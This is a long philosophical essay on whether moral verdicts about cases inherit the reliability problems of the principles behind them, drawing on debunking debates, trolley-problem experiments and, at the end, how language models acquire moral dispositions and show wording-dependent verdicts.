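A false principle need not undermine every verdict either. Lutz points out that someone who believes many conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination can still know that Kennedy was shot. Similarly, the judge who counts only humans seems able to know that beating a prisoner was wrong. This judge's principle has two halves: harming humans without their consent is wrong, and nothing else is. Condemning the beating requires only the first half, which is true. But whenever the judge concludes that an act was *not* wrong, even if no animal was involved, the conclusion relies on the second half, which is false.

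### May realists assume that their principles are true?

We could count the correct verdicts because we stipulated the true principle, which nobody can do for actual moral judgements. If the judge who counts only humans used their own principle to mark the 1,000 verdicts, every verdict would be marked correct and would seem sensitive.

Korman points out in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics* that nobody can assess counterfactuals about wrongness without taking a position on the moral facts. Realists can say that the onlooker would not have condemned Harman's hoodlums if they had not been acting wrongly. But error theorists think that nothing is wrong, so on their view the nearest world where burning the cat is not wrong is our own, where the onlooker does condemn it.

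Clarke-Doane thinks that realists may assume that some moral beliefs are true when they explain why our moral beliefs are reliable, because explanations of why eyesight is reliable also assume that our basic perceptual beliefs are true. If the reliability challenge ruled out such assumptions, nobody could meet it for eyesight either, so failing to meet it for morality would be no special reason to give up moral beliefs.

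Street finds this sort of reply trivial. In a passage quoted in the blog post *moral lottery* (2011), she compares the realist to someone who insists, with no good independent reason, that they have won the New York Lottery. There are countless coherent moral systems, and a believer in any of them could say that theirs is the true one. Street thinks a more informative answer is available for perception.

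Dogramaci tries to state the difference precisely on Street's behalf. Roughly, an explanation of a method's reliability is too trivial if it uses the method to supply premises that by themselves entail most of the method's results. For a method that consists of inferences, the explanation is too trivial if those premises entail that most of the inferences lead from truth to truth. An evolutionary explanation of eyesight's reliability may avoid this. It uses eyesight to establish facts about fossils, for example, but these facts don't entail that there is a cup on my desk.

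A moral explanation that assumes a general principle is trivial by this standard. "Harming any sentient being without consent is wrong" entails that if a particular farmer harmed a cow without its consent, the farmer acted wrongly. It does not entail that the farmer acted wrongly, since the farmer may have harmed nobody. But a judge who moves from facts about harm to verdicts relies only on conditionals of this kind, so the principle guarantees all the judge's inferences.

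Dogramaci objects that induction fails the same standard. Our ancestors survived partly because they could predict which berries were poisonous. To conclude that our own predictions are reliable, we must also assume that nature will keep behaving as it did for them, and that assumption guarantees most of our inductive inferences. It would be absurd to give up induction for this reason. So either we don't need a non-trivial explanation of our reliability, or the moral explanation is good enough.

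This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but Street's comparison still has some force. People rarely disagree about whether to expect poisonous berries to stay poisonous, but they often disagree about how much animals matter. The judge who counts only humans can give the same kind of explanation as a judge with the true principle. Assuming one's principles can therefore help a judge with true principles explain their success, but it can't show which judge is right.

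### Korman and Locke's criticism

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, agree that realists do not beg the question in any objectionable way. If we could never rely on a disputed belief, one meeting with a determined sceptic would leave us with no justified beliefs. If every source of belief needed independent support, the supporting source would need support too, without end. They therefore allow that people begin with a right to rely on their moral beliefs. But they argue that robust realists lose this right when they concede that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor depend on them.

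The reasoning they criticise tries to show that a moral belief is safe without connecting it to any moral fact:

1. Survival is good, and in all nearby worlds, feeding one's children helps them survive. So feeding one's children is good in all nearby worlds.
2. Natural selection favoured parents who believed that feeding their children is good, so people believe this in all nearby worlds.
3. So people could not easily have been wrong about it.

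The rule in the conclusion is contingent, since in some distant worlds feeding children reliably kills them. Step 1 derives the rule from a moral principle and facts about food. According to Korman and Locke, realists who have made the concession can no longer rely on that principle.

Korman and Locke support this with a story about Jack, who believes protons cause certain streaks in cloud chambers. Some Martians told him so, but only because they like the sound of the word "proton". We can suppose that a deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. Jack then learns all this. He could argue that his belief is safe because the laws of physics make it true in all nearby worlds, and he holds it in all of them. Korman and Locke think he should obviously give up the belief.

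In a variation on the story, Jack's belief is more like a verdict about a case. He learns in some ordinary way that someone has just fired a proton through a cloud chamber, and he concludes without looking that there is a streak in it. His conclusion combines a general belief from a bad source with a particular fact from a good one. It may well be sensitive. If there had been no streak, that would probably have been because nobody had fired a proton, and Jack might have known that. But Korman and Locke plausibly say that he should suspend judgement about the streak once he learns where his general belief came from. If so, a verdict can be sensitive and still inherit a problem from the principle behind it.

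Clarke-Doane asks how information could oblige people to give up beliefs without threatening their judgement that those beliefs were all but bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that information can threaten a judgement either by providing a reason to think it false or by taking away the reasons for thinking it true. Jack's discovery takes away his reason for thinking that protons cause the streaks, and he needed that belief to argue that it was bound to be true.

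It is harder to say exactly what sort of explanation a belief needs. The fact that the sun will rise tomorrow does not explain anyone's belief that it will, but the belief is reasonable. Korman and Locke therefore suggest a more permissive rule, on which people should give up a belief about some domain if they think no facts in that domain explain the belief or are explained by it. The belief about tomorrow's sunrise passes if its domain is sunrises, because past sunrises explain it, but fails if its domain is the future. Korman and Locke admit they still need an account of which domains count.

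This gap matters especially for case verdicts. The belief that the manager acted wrongly is about both the manager and wrongness. Facts about the manager help explain that belief, but robust realists say that facts about wrongness do not. So whether the verdict passes the rule depends on which domain is relevant. Korman and Locke apply the rule to the moral domain, which seems right if the question is why anyone should trust the moral part of the verdict. The story about Jack supports this choice because his good evidence about the proton does not save his belief about the streak.

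### Third-factor explanations

Many realists respond to Street as Enoch does, with a third factor that explains both our moral beliefs and the moral facts. Enoch's explanation assumes that survival is good. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, relies instead on the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this is true, natural selection gave people many true beliefs about value, because it led them to value many of the things they enjoy. If it is false, many of those beliefs are false, which Skarsaune thinks a realist can accept. Erik Wielenberg applies the same strategy to rights. If certain mental capacities are enough to give a creature rights, and no creature could believe it had rights without them, then any creature that believes it has rights is correct.

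In each account, a natural fact causes a moral belief and also, together with an assumed principle, makes that belief true. Suppose a parent gives a hungry child a meal, and we think this was good. The fact that meals keep children alive helps to explain why we think so and, assuming that survival is good, why we are right.

Natural facts might explain why people believe the pure principle that survival is good, but they can't help to make it true. Schechter, who finds third-factor accounts plausible, accepts that someone might still want to know why the "aim" of natural selection has positive value. Appealing to a deeper principle would only raise the same question about that principle.

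A third-factor explanation can also seem more or less successful depending on the principle it assumes. Suppose that natural selection led people to care about humans but hardly at all about animals, and so to judge the 1,000 cases as the first judge does. If we assume that harming any sentient being without consent is wrong, this account explains why people are right about the 900 human cases and mistaken about 60 of the animal cases. If we assume that only harm to humans is wrong, the same account explains why they are right about all 1,000.

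Lutz describes a third factor as an indirect connection between moral facts and moral beliefs, through the natural facts that lead to both. He grants that such a connection could explain why the beliefs match the facts, but denies that it is enough for knowledge, because indirect connections are too easy to find. If the Big Bang caused everything, every belief shares a cause with every fact, including facts that people believe only by accident.

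Lutz also argues that when an indirect connection seems to support knowledge, the knowledge rests on an inference. For example, someone who has seen pots of water boil on lit stoves can know by inference that another pot will boil. Knowledge that does not rest on an inference requires a direct connection, in which the fact itself helps explain the experiences or other mental states on which the belief is based.

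By this standard, an auditor might know what the manager did, since the transfer explains the records that the auditor reads. The auditor could then infer that the manager acted wrongly, but only by using a moral premise. According to robust realism, moral facts don't explain anyone's experiences, so the auditor can't know a basic moral premise directly. Lutz leaves open whether people could infer moral conclusions from non-moral knowledge alone, though he thinks the gap between "is" and "ought" is a serious obstacle. If they can't, the auditor won't gain moral knowledge even from perfect records.

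Lutz's standard is demanding, and philosophers who think people can know basic principles by reflection will reject it. But even they can accept that a third factor leaves the auditor's moral premise unsupported.

### If our verdicts had been different

One of Clarke-Doane's remarks might seem to show that verdicts are independent of principles. When Darwin imagines people with the moral beliefs of hive-bees, Clarke-Doane says, those beliefs must be explanatorily basic. If our *non-basic* beliefs had been different, they "would not plausibly have been false", given that they are actually true. The idea seems to be that we would have had a different belief about the invasion of Iraq only if the invasion itself had been different.

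This sounds like the claim that the belief is sensitive, but the two conditionals run in opposite directions:

- **Sensitivity:** If the invasion had not been wrong, people would not have believed that it was.
- **Clarke-Doane's remark:** If people had believed that the invasion was not wrong, it would not have been wrong.

A realist can accept the second conditional without thinking that beliefs make invasions right or wrong. It might be true because the different belief would have been a response to a different invasion. But neither conditional implies the other, and people could also have reached a different verdict because they were misinformed about the actual invasion or held different principles about war. In either case, the new verdict could have been false.

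The example of the judge with the two handbooks shows that one of the conditionals can be true while the other is false. Suppose the judge tossed the coin this morning, and the case concerns a man who has beaten his dog for years. The judge's condemnation is sensitive, because if the man had not been doing wrong, he would not have been beating the dog. But if the judge had approved of the man's conduct, it would most likely have been because the coin landed the other way. The man would still have beaten the dog, so the judge's verdict would have been false.

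Ordinary people also change their verdicts without learning new non-moral facts. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a philosophical argument about animals may already have known what happens on farms. If so, they reached opposite verdicts on the same facts, and one of those verdicts was false.

Clarke-Doane's remark is plausible if we hold people's principles fixed and assume that the people are well informed. That may be all he intended, since he was trying to identify which beliefs Darwin's example could threaten. But on this reading, the remark does not show that our verdicts would still be true if our principles were different. He also allows that a cultural history could show that our basic moral beliefs are unsafe. If so, it could also show that many of our verdicts are unsafe, namely those on which the alternative principles conflict with ours.

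### Does the challenge apply to verdicts?

Perception can explain why our verdicts change correctly from case to case, but not why they are correct, so it does not show that the reliability challenge applies only to principles. Imagine a judge who condemns all and only the acts that harm nobody. In the 1,000 cases, this judge's verdict would have changed whenever the moral status of the act had changed, yet every verdict is false. The judge's eyesight and knowledge of the facts may be perfect. To explain why our own verdicts are not like this, we need to explain why we condemn acts that cause harm and not acts that don't, which requires explaining why we hold the right principles.

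So it is more plausible that verdicts inherit the challenge, though not all to the same degree, at least where safety is concerned. Suppose a society could easily have adopted any of five moral codes, and all five condemn torturing prisoners for fun but only one condemns eating meat. Its members could easily have been wrong about eating meat, whichever view is correct. If torturing prisoners for fun is wrong, they could not easily have been wrong about that, even though they could easily have accepted a false code. A verdict can therefore be safer than belief in any of the complete codes that support it.

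But this kind of agreement does not meet the demand for an explanation. Some of Street's countless coherent systems approve of torture, and a realist still has to explain why the codes people could easily have adopted are closer to the truth than those systems are. If the Martians could easily have told Jack any of five stories about protons, and all five implied that there was a streak in the chamber, he would still have no good reason to believe there was one.

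The remaining answer is that the challenge applies to neither principles nor verdicts. If Clarke-Doane is right that safe and sensitive beliefs need no further connection to the facts, many verdicts and at least the core principles behind them survive the challenge, assuming those principles are true. Dogramaci reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks moral explanations are no worse than our explanation of why induction works. On either view, verdicts would inherit no reliability problem from principles.

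Defenders of this answer need to explain why Jack should give up his belief when realists may keep theirs. As with Parfit's hypnotist, they could describe the source of the belief broadly and say that Jack's belief is unsafe because choosing words for their sound easily leads to false claims. To say that the source of our own principles is better, realists have to point to the other principles it has produced and claim that most of them are true.

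## Do people learn principles from cases, or judge cases by principles?

If a problem with a principle is also a problem for the verdicts based on it, it matters where people get their principles. An auditor who condemns the embezzling manager may have learned a rule against taking what others have entrusted to you, and then applied it to the manager. Or the auditor may have seen that several thefts were wrong and drawn the rule from them. An auditor who reached the rule this way can answer doubts about it by pointing to the verdicts that support it. But if the rule had already shaped those verdicts, a reason to doubt the rule is also a reason to doubt them.

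People need not acquire beliefs in the order in which those beliefs support one another. A child may hear that stealing is wrong years before judging any theft, and as an adult may go on believing it only because it fits their judgments about particular thefts. Philosophers have mostly argued about which beliefs support which, while psychologists have mostly studied what causes people to hold them.

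### Sidgwick on conscience and rules

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick distinguishes three kinds of intuitionism, the view that people can see some moral truths directly. The three kinds differ in how general these truths are.

On the *perceptional* view, people see that a particular act is right or wrong. Popular talk of conscience suggests this, since someone who trusts their conscience is supposed to judge the case in front of them without rules, or even against the rules. Any general principle is then an induction from particular judgements, as a generalisation in physics is from observations. Sidgwick reads Socrates as defining justice this way, by comparing acts that people commonly called just and looking for a general statement that fitted them all.

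Sidgwick thinks few people are satisfied with this for long. They notice that the same conduct sometimes looks right to them and sometimes wrong, though they have learned nothing important about the circumstances. They also find that equally competent people disagree. So they turn to general rules, and on the *dogmatic* view they can see directly that some of these are true. Ordinary people grasp the rules well enough for most purposes, and the moralist's job is to make them precise and consistent. But even a complete and consistent code may seem "an accidental aggregate of precepts", so the *philosophical* intuitionist looks for one or a few deeper principles from which the rules follow. Sidgwick adds that most people's moral reasoning mixes all three.

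Moving to rules helps only if people are steadier about rules than about cases, and Sidgwick doesn't show here that they are. But his first complaint matters for reliability, because if a person's verdict changes while their view of the facts stays the same, the fault must lie in the moral part of the verdict. Psychologists can test whether this happens without deciding which verdict is true.

### Ross on seeing a principle in an instance

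Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, holds that people know some general moral truths but can only form opinions about what to do overall. The general truths concern *prima facie duties*, features that count towards an act being one's duty but can be outweighed by other features. Ross's list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, helping others and not injuring them. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The promise still counts, but preventing the accident counts for more. Ross thinks a person must study each situation until they form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is the most pressing.

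According to the university notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, Ross thinks that people reach moral principles by considering a single act whose *prima facie* rightness is self-evident. Someone who thinks about keeping a particular promise sees that having promised counts in favour of keeping it, whatever they ought to do in the end. On this view, knowledge of the principles is not derived from overall verdicts about cases, which are only opinions.

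This insight does not depend on the facts of the case. Suppose a woman believes she promised to return a book, sees that the promise is a reason to return it, and then discovers that she never made it. She was wrong about the book, but she has no new reason to doubt that promises give people reasons to keep them. Similarly, a child who learns that 2 + 2 = 4 by counting shells needn't give it up if one of the shells turns out to be a pebble.

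Ross does sometimes use overall verdicts as evidence. G. E. Moore had claimed that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Ross imagines a case in which keeping a promise would do exactly as much good as helping someone to whom he had promised nothing. He would not hesitate to think it his duty to keep the promise, but on Moore's theory the two acts are equally right. Ross can be more confident here than in most real decisions because he has stipulated that the benefits are equal and left out every other duty.

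### Reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named and Swinburne relies on, people who find that a plausible principle conflicts with a confident verdict revise whichever seems less credible on reflection. They continue until their principles and verdicts fit together, without treating either as the foundation.

The principle "always save the greater number" fits the verdict that a doctor with limited medicine should treat five patients rather than one. But it conflicts with the verdict that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give organs to five others, and most people would revise the principle rather than the verdict. In contrast, someone who had always thought it fine to ignore distant famines might give up that verdict after accepting that distance makes no moral difference.

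The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes the objection that this method is morally conservative. A related worry is that a judge can reach equilibrium without being reliable. The judge from the last section who counts only harm to humans is already in equilibrium, because all 1,000 verdicts fit the judge's principle. But the principle produced those verdicts, so the agreement is no evidence that the principle is true.

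Verdicts support a principle much more strongly when they are independent. Suppose someone thinks that a principle is as likely to be true as false, and that a verdict from a decent source has an 80% chance of fitting the principle if it is true and a 50% chance if it is false. One verdict that fits raises the odds in favour of the principle from 1:1 to 1.6:1. Ten independent verdicts that all fit raise them to about 110:1. But if all ten come from a single moral outlook, so that either all of them fit or none do, they raise the odds only to 1.6:1.

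Korman and Locke argue that robust realists lose the right to rely on people's starting judgements, and making those judgements more coherent does not restore that right. A defender of the method can say that it was only supposed to build on the credibility those judgements already have, but this does not answer the argument.

### Most of the evidence comes from stories

Moral philosophers usually test principles against invented cases, and the best-known are the two versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In *Push*, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push someone in front of it. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the person. The usual justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to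 a good result than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect.

These verdicts don't depend on whether there really was a boxcar, so they belong with the principles in the four-cell table at the start. Someone who appeals to Switch and Push to support double effect is therefore using two beliefs about necessary truths to support a third. If there is a general problem about how people could be reliable about necessary moral truths, it affects all three beliefs.

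Verdicts on actual cases are contingent, but the contingent part does not support the principle, so it does not make the support more independent. Suppose the auditor counts the manager's theft as evidence for the rule about entrusted property, then learns that the client had agreed to the transfer. The auditor withdraws the verdict but still thinks the act would have been wrong without the client's consent. This conditional judgement supports the rule as well as the original verdict did, and it is necessary if true, provided it describes the case completely.

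Real events can still teach people things they would not have put in a story. Someone who has only imagined solitary confinement may not realise what months of it do to a prisoner. But once they learn this, they could include it in a story, and their verdict on that story would support a principle just as well as a verdict on a real prison.

Some contingent evidence remains, but it is about the people judging the cases. Researchers can find out whether people agree, whether their verdicts stay the same from day to day, and whether factors such as the order of the questions affect those verdicts. This evidence doesn't presuppose any particular moral principle, and it can show that some verdicts are a poor basis for a principle.

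### Could anyone learn a morality without a pattern?

People can judge cases that are unlike any they have met. In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that this would be impossible if morality had no general principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument in roughly these steps:

1. Worlds that are the same in every natural respect are also the same morally.
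2. So there is a true conditional of the form "if an act is N, it is right", where N stands for a possibly endless list of natural descriptions, "N₁ or N₂ or N₃ …".
3. The descriptions on the list must have something in common. Otherwise people, who meet only a few of the acts, could not have learned to apply the word "right" to the others.
4. A true conditional whose cases have something in common is a moral principle.
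5. So there are true moral principles.

Step 3 does not follow from supervenience alone. In the earlier example of thirty features and over a billion possible cases, a learner who had studied 1,000 cases would have seen fewer than one in a million. If the correct verdicts followed no pattern, the learner could infer nothing about the rest from those 1,000.

Dancy replies that people can learn a word even if the things it applies to share no feature. According to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, people learn "bird" from typical features such as flying and having feathers. A penguin can't fly, but it has enough of the other features to count. Dancy thinks people might learn "right" in the same way. The encyclopedia leaves open whether "right" is enough like "bird" for this to work.

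In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy compares moral knowledge with knowing the word "and". The word joins two claims in some sentences, but it does something else in "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers know a range of contributions the word can make and can understand new ones. Similarly, Dancy suggests, an experienced moral judge knows the range of differences that cruelty can make to an act.

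These are good objections to the claim that all right acts share a single feature. But "having enough of the features typical of birds" is a kind of pattern, and people can recognise new birds only because the birds resemble familiar ones in the relevant ways. Dancy's examples suggest that the pattern in morality may be too loose to state as a principle, though they don't show that people could manage without any pattern.

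The argument has a bigger gap, because being competent with a moral word does not guarantee being right. Someone who grew up in a slave-owning society could have learned to call it "right" to return a runaway slave, and could have applied the word to new cases just as their neighbours did. So the argument shows a pattern in how people judge. It shows a pattern in the moral facts only if people's judgements about new cases are reliable, and that reliability is what the realist was asked to explain. The argument does show that, barring luck, people with limited experience can be reliable about unfamiliar cases only if the true verdicts follow a pattern they can pick up.

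### Verdicts that people cannot explain

People might pick up a moral pattern without being able to describe it. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) compares moral judgement to grammar, building on a suggestion by Rawls and on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. English speakers notice that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Hauser and colleagues propose that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions.

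Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people can state the principles that their verdicts fit. They studied three:

- **Action:** harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by failing to act.
- **Intention:** harm intended as a means is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect (double effect again).
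- **Contact:** harm caused by touching the victim is worse than equal harm caused without touching them.

The experimenters wrote 18 pairs of stories, six for each principle, and tried to vary only one factor within each pair. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar, slowing the boxcar and saving five people. Frank saves the five by pushing the man with his hands, so comparing Evan with Frank tests the contact principle. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, which tests the action principle. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in its path, which tests the intention principle.

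On a website, 332 people rated each protagonist's conduct from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("obligatory"). Average ratings differed in the predicted direction for all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 17. The experimenters then showed subjects some of the pairs where their own ratings had fitted the principle, and asked them to explain why they had rated one story as more permissible. They analysed 526 explanations and counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings.

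| Principle | Gave a sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Some subjects claimed that they had pressed the wrong button, or assumed facts that the story ruled out. They gave such explanations for 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged, but for only 5% of the action pairs. Ordinary slips should have been equally common for all three principles, so Cushman and colleagues conclude that people made up some of these explanations because they couldn't justify their ratings.

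These results undermine the assumption that people generally reach verdicts by consciously applying principles, but they don't show that each subject has an unconscious rule. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" for any single factor that consistently shifts verdicts, without assuming anything about the mechanism. Many of the average shifts were also small. Four of the six intention pairs differed by 0.3 points or less on the seven-point scale, so a subject whose ratings fitted the principle on one pair may not have followed it in general. However, the gap between principles remained when the experimenters controlled for the size of the shifts.

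Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used a large online data set to study double effect on its own. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), some of these patterns of judgement are in place by early childhood, which makes it even less likely that people learn them from explicit philosophical principles.

English speakers' habits settle which order of adjectives is correct in English. Robust realists think morality differs from grammar in this respect, because they deny that anyone's habits settle which acts are wrong. So even if a moral faculty explains why people distinguish Evan from Dennis, it doesn't explain why they would be right to do so.

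### Changing the order of the stories

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed philosophers and two comparison groups the same stories in different orders. Among philosophers, 73% gave Push and Switch the same moral rating when they saw Push first, compared with 54% when they saw Switch first. The order affected the other groups about as much, even though philosophers have usually thought about double effect already and might be expected to judge cases by principles they accept.

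At the end, the experimenters asked whether using one person's death as a means to saving several people is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The experimenters had also varied the order of a second pair of stories, about moral luck. When both orders encouraged people to treat the paired stories differently, 70% endorsed double effect, compared with 28% when both encouraged people to treat them alike. Among people with philosophy PhDs who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers had reached their verdicts for other reasons and then chosen a principle to fit.

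A commenter on that post, Jeremy Pierce, objected that particularists think people *should* do ethics by finding a principle to fit their verdicts. Doing so is also part of reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what influences the verdicts, since philosophers would not accept the order of the stories as a reason for preferring one principle to another. His reply seems right, because choosing a principle to fit one's verdicts is reasonable only if the verdicts deserve some trust.

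A larger follow-up confirmed only part of this result. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to reflect carefully and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Across all respondents, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first. The experimenters found no evidence that reflection, expertise, or having a stable opinion beforehand reduced such order effects. But this time the order of the stories had no clear effect on whether philosophers endorsed double effect. When Switch came first, 59% endorsed it, compared with 62% when Switch came second.

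So there is good evidence that the order in which people see these stories changes their verdicts, but it is unclear how often it also changes their principles. Principles can also influence verdicts. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged harmful choices one at a time, the moral rules they endorsed affected how much they approved of those choices.

The order effect shows that some verdicts are unsafe, whichever verdict is true. The experimenters assigned the order at random, so the gap between 45% and 24% suggests that at least a fifth of people would have answered differently about whether Push and Switch are morally equivalent if the order had been different. The stories stayed the same, so at least one of the two answers must be false. Anyone in this group who answered correctly could easily have answered incorrectly.

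Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that perceptual judgements also show order effects, and we don't stop trusting perception for that reason. They are right that some instability is tolerable, so the size of the effects matters. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the standard method of normative ethics, partly by disputing what expertise with thought experiments requires. The results also concern a few deliberately difficult stories, so they give little reason to doubt clearer verdicts, such as that it is wrong to burn a cat for fun.

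These experiments can show that verdicts conflict, but they don't measure moral truth, so they can't show which verdict is correct or whether stable verdicts are correct. When another commenter asked whether philosophers would give steadier answers if they knew about order effects, Schwitzgebel replied that their answers might stabilise without tracking the moral truth.

### Following, believing and stating a principle

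The experiments suggest that philosophers should distinguish three things they often describe as "having" a principle. A person *follows* a principle if their verdicts vary as it requires, *believes* it if they think it is true, and can *state* it if they can put it into words. Most of the explanations for the intention pairs came from people whose ratings fitted a principle they did not state. Some subjects identified the contact principle behind their ratings but rejected it. One said they must have been fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man.

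People can also believe a principle without following it. Of the philosophers who saw Push first in the 2012 experiment, 73% gave Push and Switch the same rating and 46% later endorsed double effect. These figures add up to 119%, so at least about 19% of the group did both. Perhaps some of them thought that another difference between the stories made up for using a person as a means, but it seems more likely that many did not apply the doctrine to the stories.

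To judge cases reliably, a person only has to follow the right pattern, not consider the principle that describes it. Someone who has never thought about double effect has no belief in it that could be sensitive or safe, but their verdicts on Evan and Dennis can still be true or false. The reliability challenge is therefore slightly different for them, because the realist has to explain why the pattern in their verdicts matches the moral facts.

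People who can state the pattern have a chance to correct it. Subjects who noticed that physical contact had influenced them could ask whether it should have, and many decided that it should not. But that decision was itself a moral judgement. If touching a victim does make a harm worse, they were wrong to reject its influence on their original ratings.

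## Could an AI be reliable about cases but not about principles?

Suppose the bank replaces its auditor with a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a vast number of examples. The model condemns the manager's transfer, but would have cleared it if the file had contained the client's written consent. It seems to follow the right pattern, at least for this kind of case. Whether it could follow that pattern and still be unreliable about principles depends on what "unreliable about principles" means.

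### Three ways to lack reliability about principles

An AI might have no beliefs about principles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements. A system like this may never represent any general moral claim. It could still be counterfactually reliable about cases, because that requires only that its verdicts depend on the right features of each case. The same is true of people who follow a principle they have never considered.

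A system may instead state principles that are false or that don't match its verdicts. Suppose the model auditor writes, when asked, that it is always wrong to move a client's money into a private account. That is false, since the client may have agreed, and the model's own verdicts contradict it. The verdicts can still be reliable if the model doesn't use the principle to reach them. But many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the auditor derives its verdicts from the false principle, it will condemn the transfer even when the client's consent is in the file, and it will be reliable only about the kinds of case where the false principle and the true one give the same verdict. If the stated principle is true, any verdicts that contradict it are false.

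The model's verdicts might also fit the true principles even though nothing explains why it acquired those principles rather than others. Suppose its developers tossed a coin to choose between two collections of training text, only one of which would lead it to the true principles. As with the judge who tossed a coin between two moral handbooks, the model's verdicts could be sensitive but would be unsafe wherever the other collection would have led to a different verdict.

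The developers of a real language model have records of how they trained it, so they can say a lot about why it acquired its principles. But that history may have no link to the truth of the principles. This is the reliability challenge again, and a model could give perfect verdicts even if no one could answer it.

### How a language model acquires moral dispositions

Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model to a die with billions of sides, on which more likely words take up more sides. The model rolls the die, adds the word to the text and starts again. People who write about embezzlement mostly condemn it, so a model that predicts their writing well will usually condemn it too, without needing to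 be given a rule about property.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that many researchers had expected to need something quite different, such as programming a moral theory into a machine or inferring values from people's choices. They think prediction and feedback turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning.

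Some developers also train on written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, it generally ranks not undermining appropriate human oversight above ethics, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. So Anthropic does not assume that training on a good document guarantees good values. That seems right. Training on a principle makes some outputs more likely, but it does not force the model to use the principle as a premise, so a model could learn to recite the principle without learning to follow it.

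These stages may affect different parts of a model's behaviour. According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), the models it covers develop a broad representation of morality while learning to predict text. Later training adds a thin control over whether to refuse a request, which uses only a narrow part of that representation concerned with harm.

### If the case had been different, or if people had been

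Two counterfactuals about the model auditor may both be true:

- If the client had agreed to the transfer, the model would not have condemned the manager.
- If people had generally thought that managers may help themselves to clients' money, the model would not have condemned the manager.

We want an auditor's verdict on a transfer to depend on whether the client agreed to it. The verdict also depends on human opinion, which looks worrying to a realist, because a change in opinion would have changed the verdict without changing the moral principles. But this doesn't undermine the first dependence. In the nearest world where the transfer was permissible, the client agreed, and people hold the same opinions about theft and have written the same books.

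Depending on human opinion is not always a defect either. A model that recommends aspirin for headaches does so because people have written that it helps. If aspirin had been poisonous, people would have written that instead, and the model would have warned against it. Human writing therefore connects the model to facts about aspirin. Robust realists cannot give the same explanation for pure moral principles, because they think moral facts have no effect on what anyone writes. The model inherits whatever connection people have to the moral facts, which may be none.

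Some evidence suggests that models' verdicts depend on whose opinions they learned. Delphi learned its judgements mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' answers to versions of the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars, change with the language of the question. The answers agree well with human answers in some languages and poorly in others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related worry that training mainly on English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

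People's verdicts also depend on their upbringing, but nobody can raise the same child in two different ways and compare the results. Developers can make this comparison with a model by training two copies on different texts. A verdict that both copies gave would be more robust to changes in opinion than a verdict that only one gave, though both sets of texts might contain the same mistake.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

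*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people in a series of studies. The first used 285 people from a representative US sample and 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and 13 of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. In these, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing.

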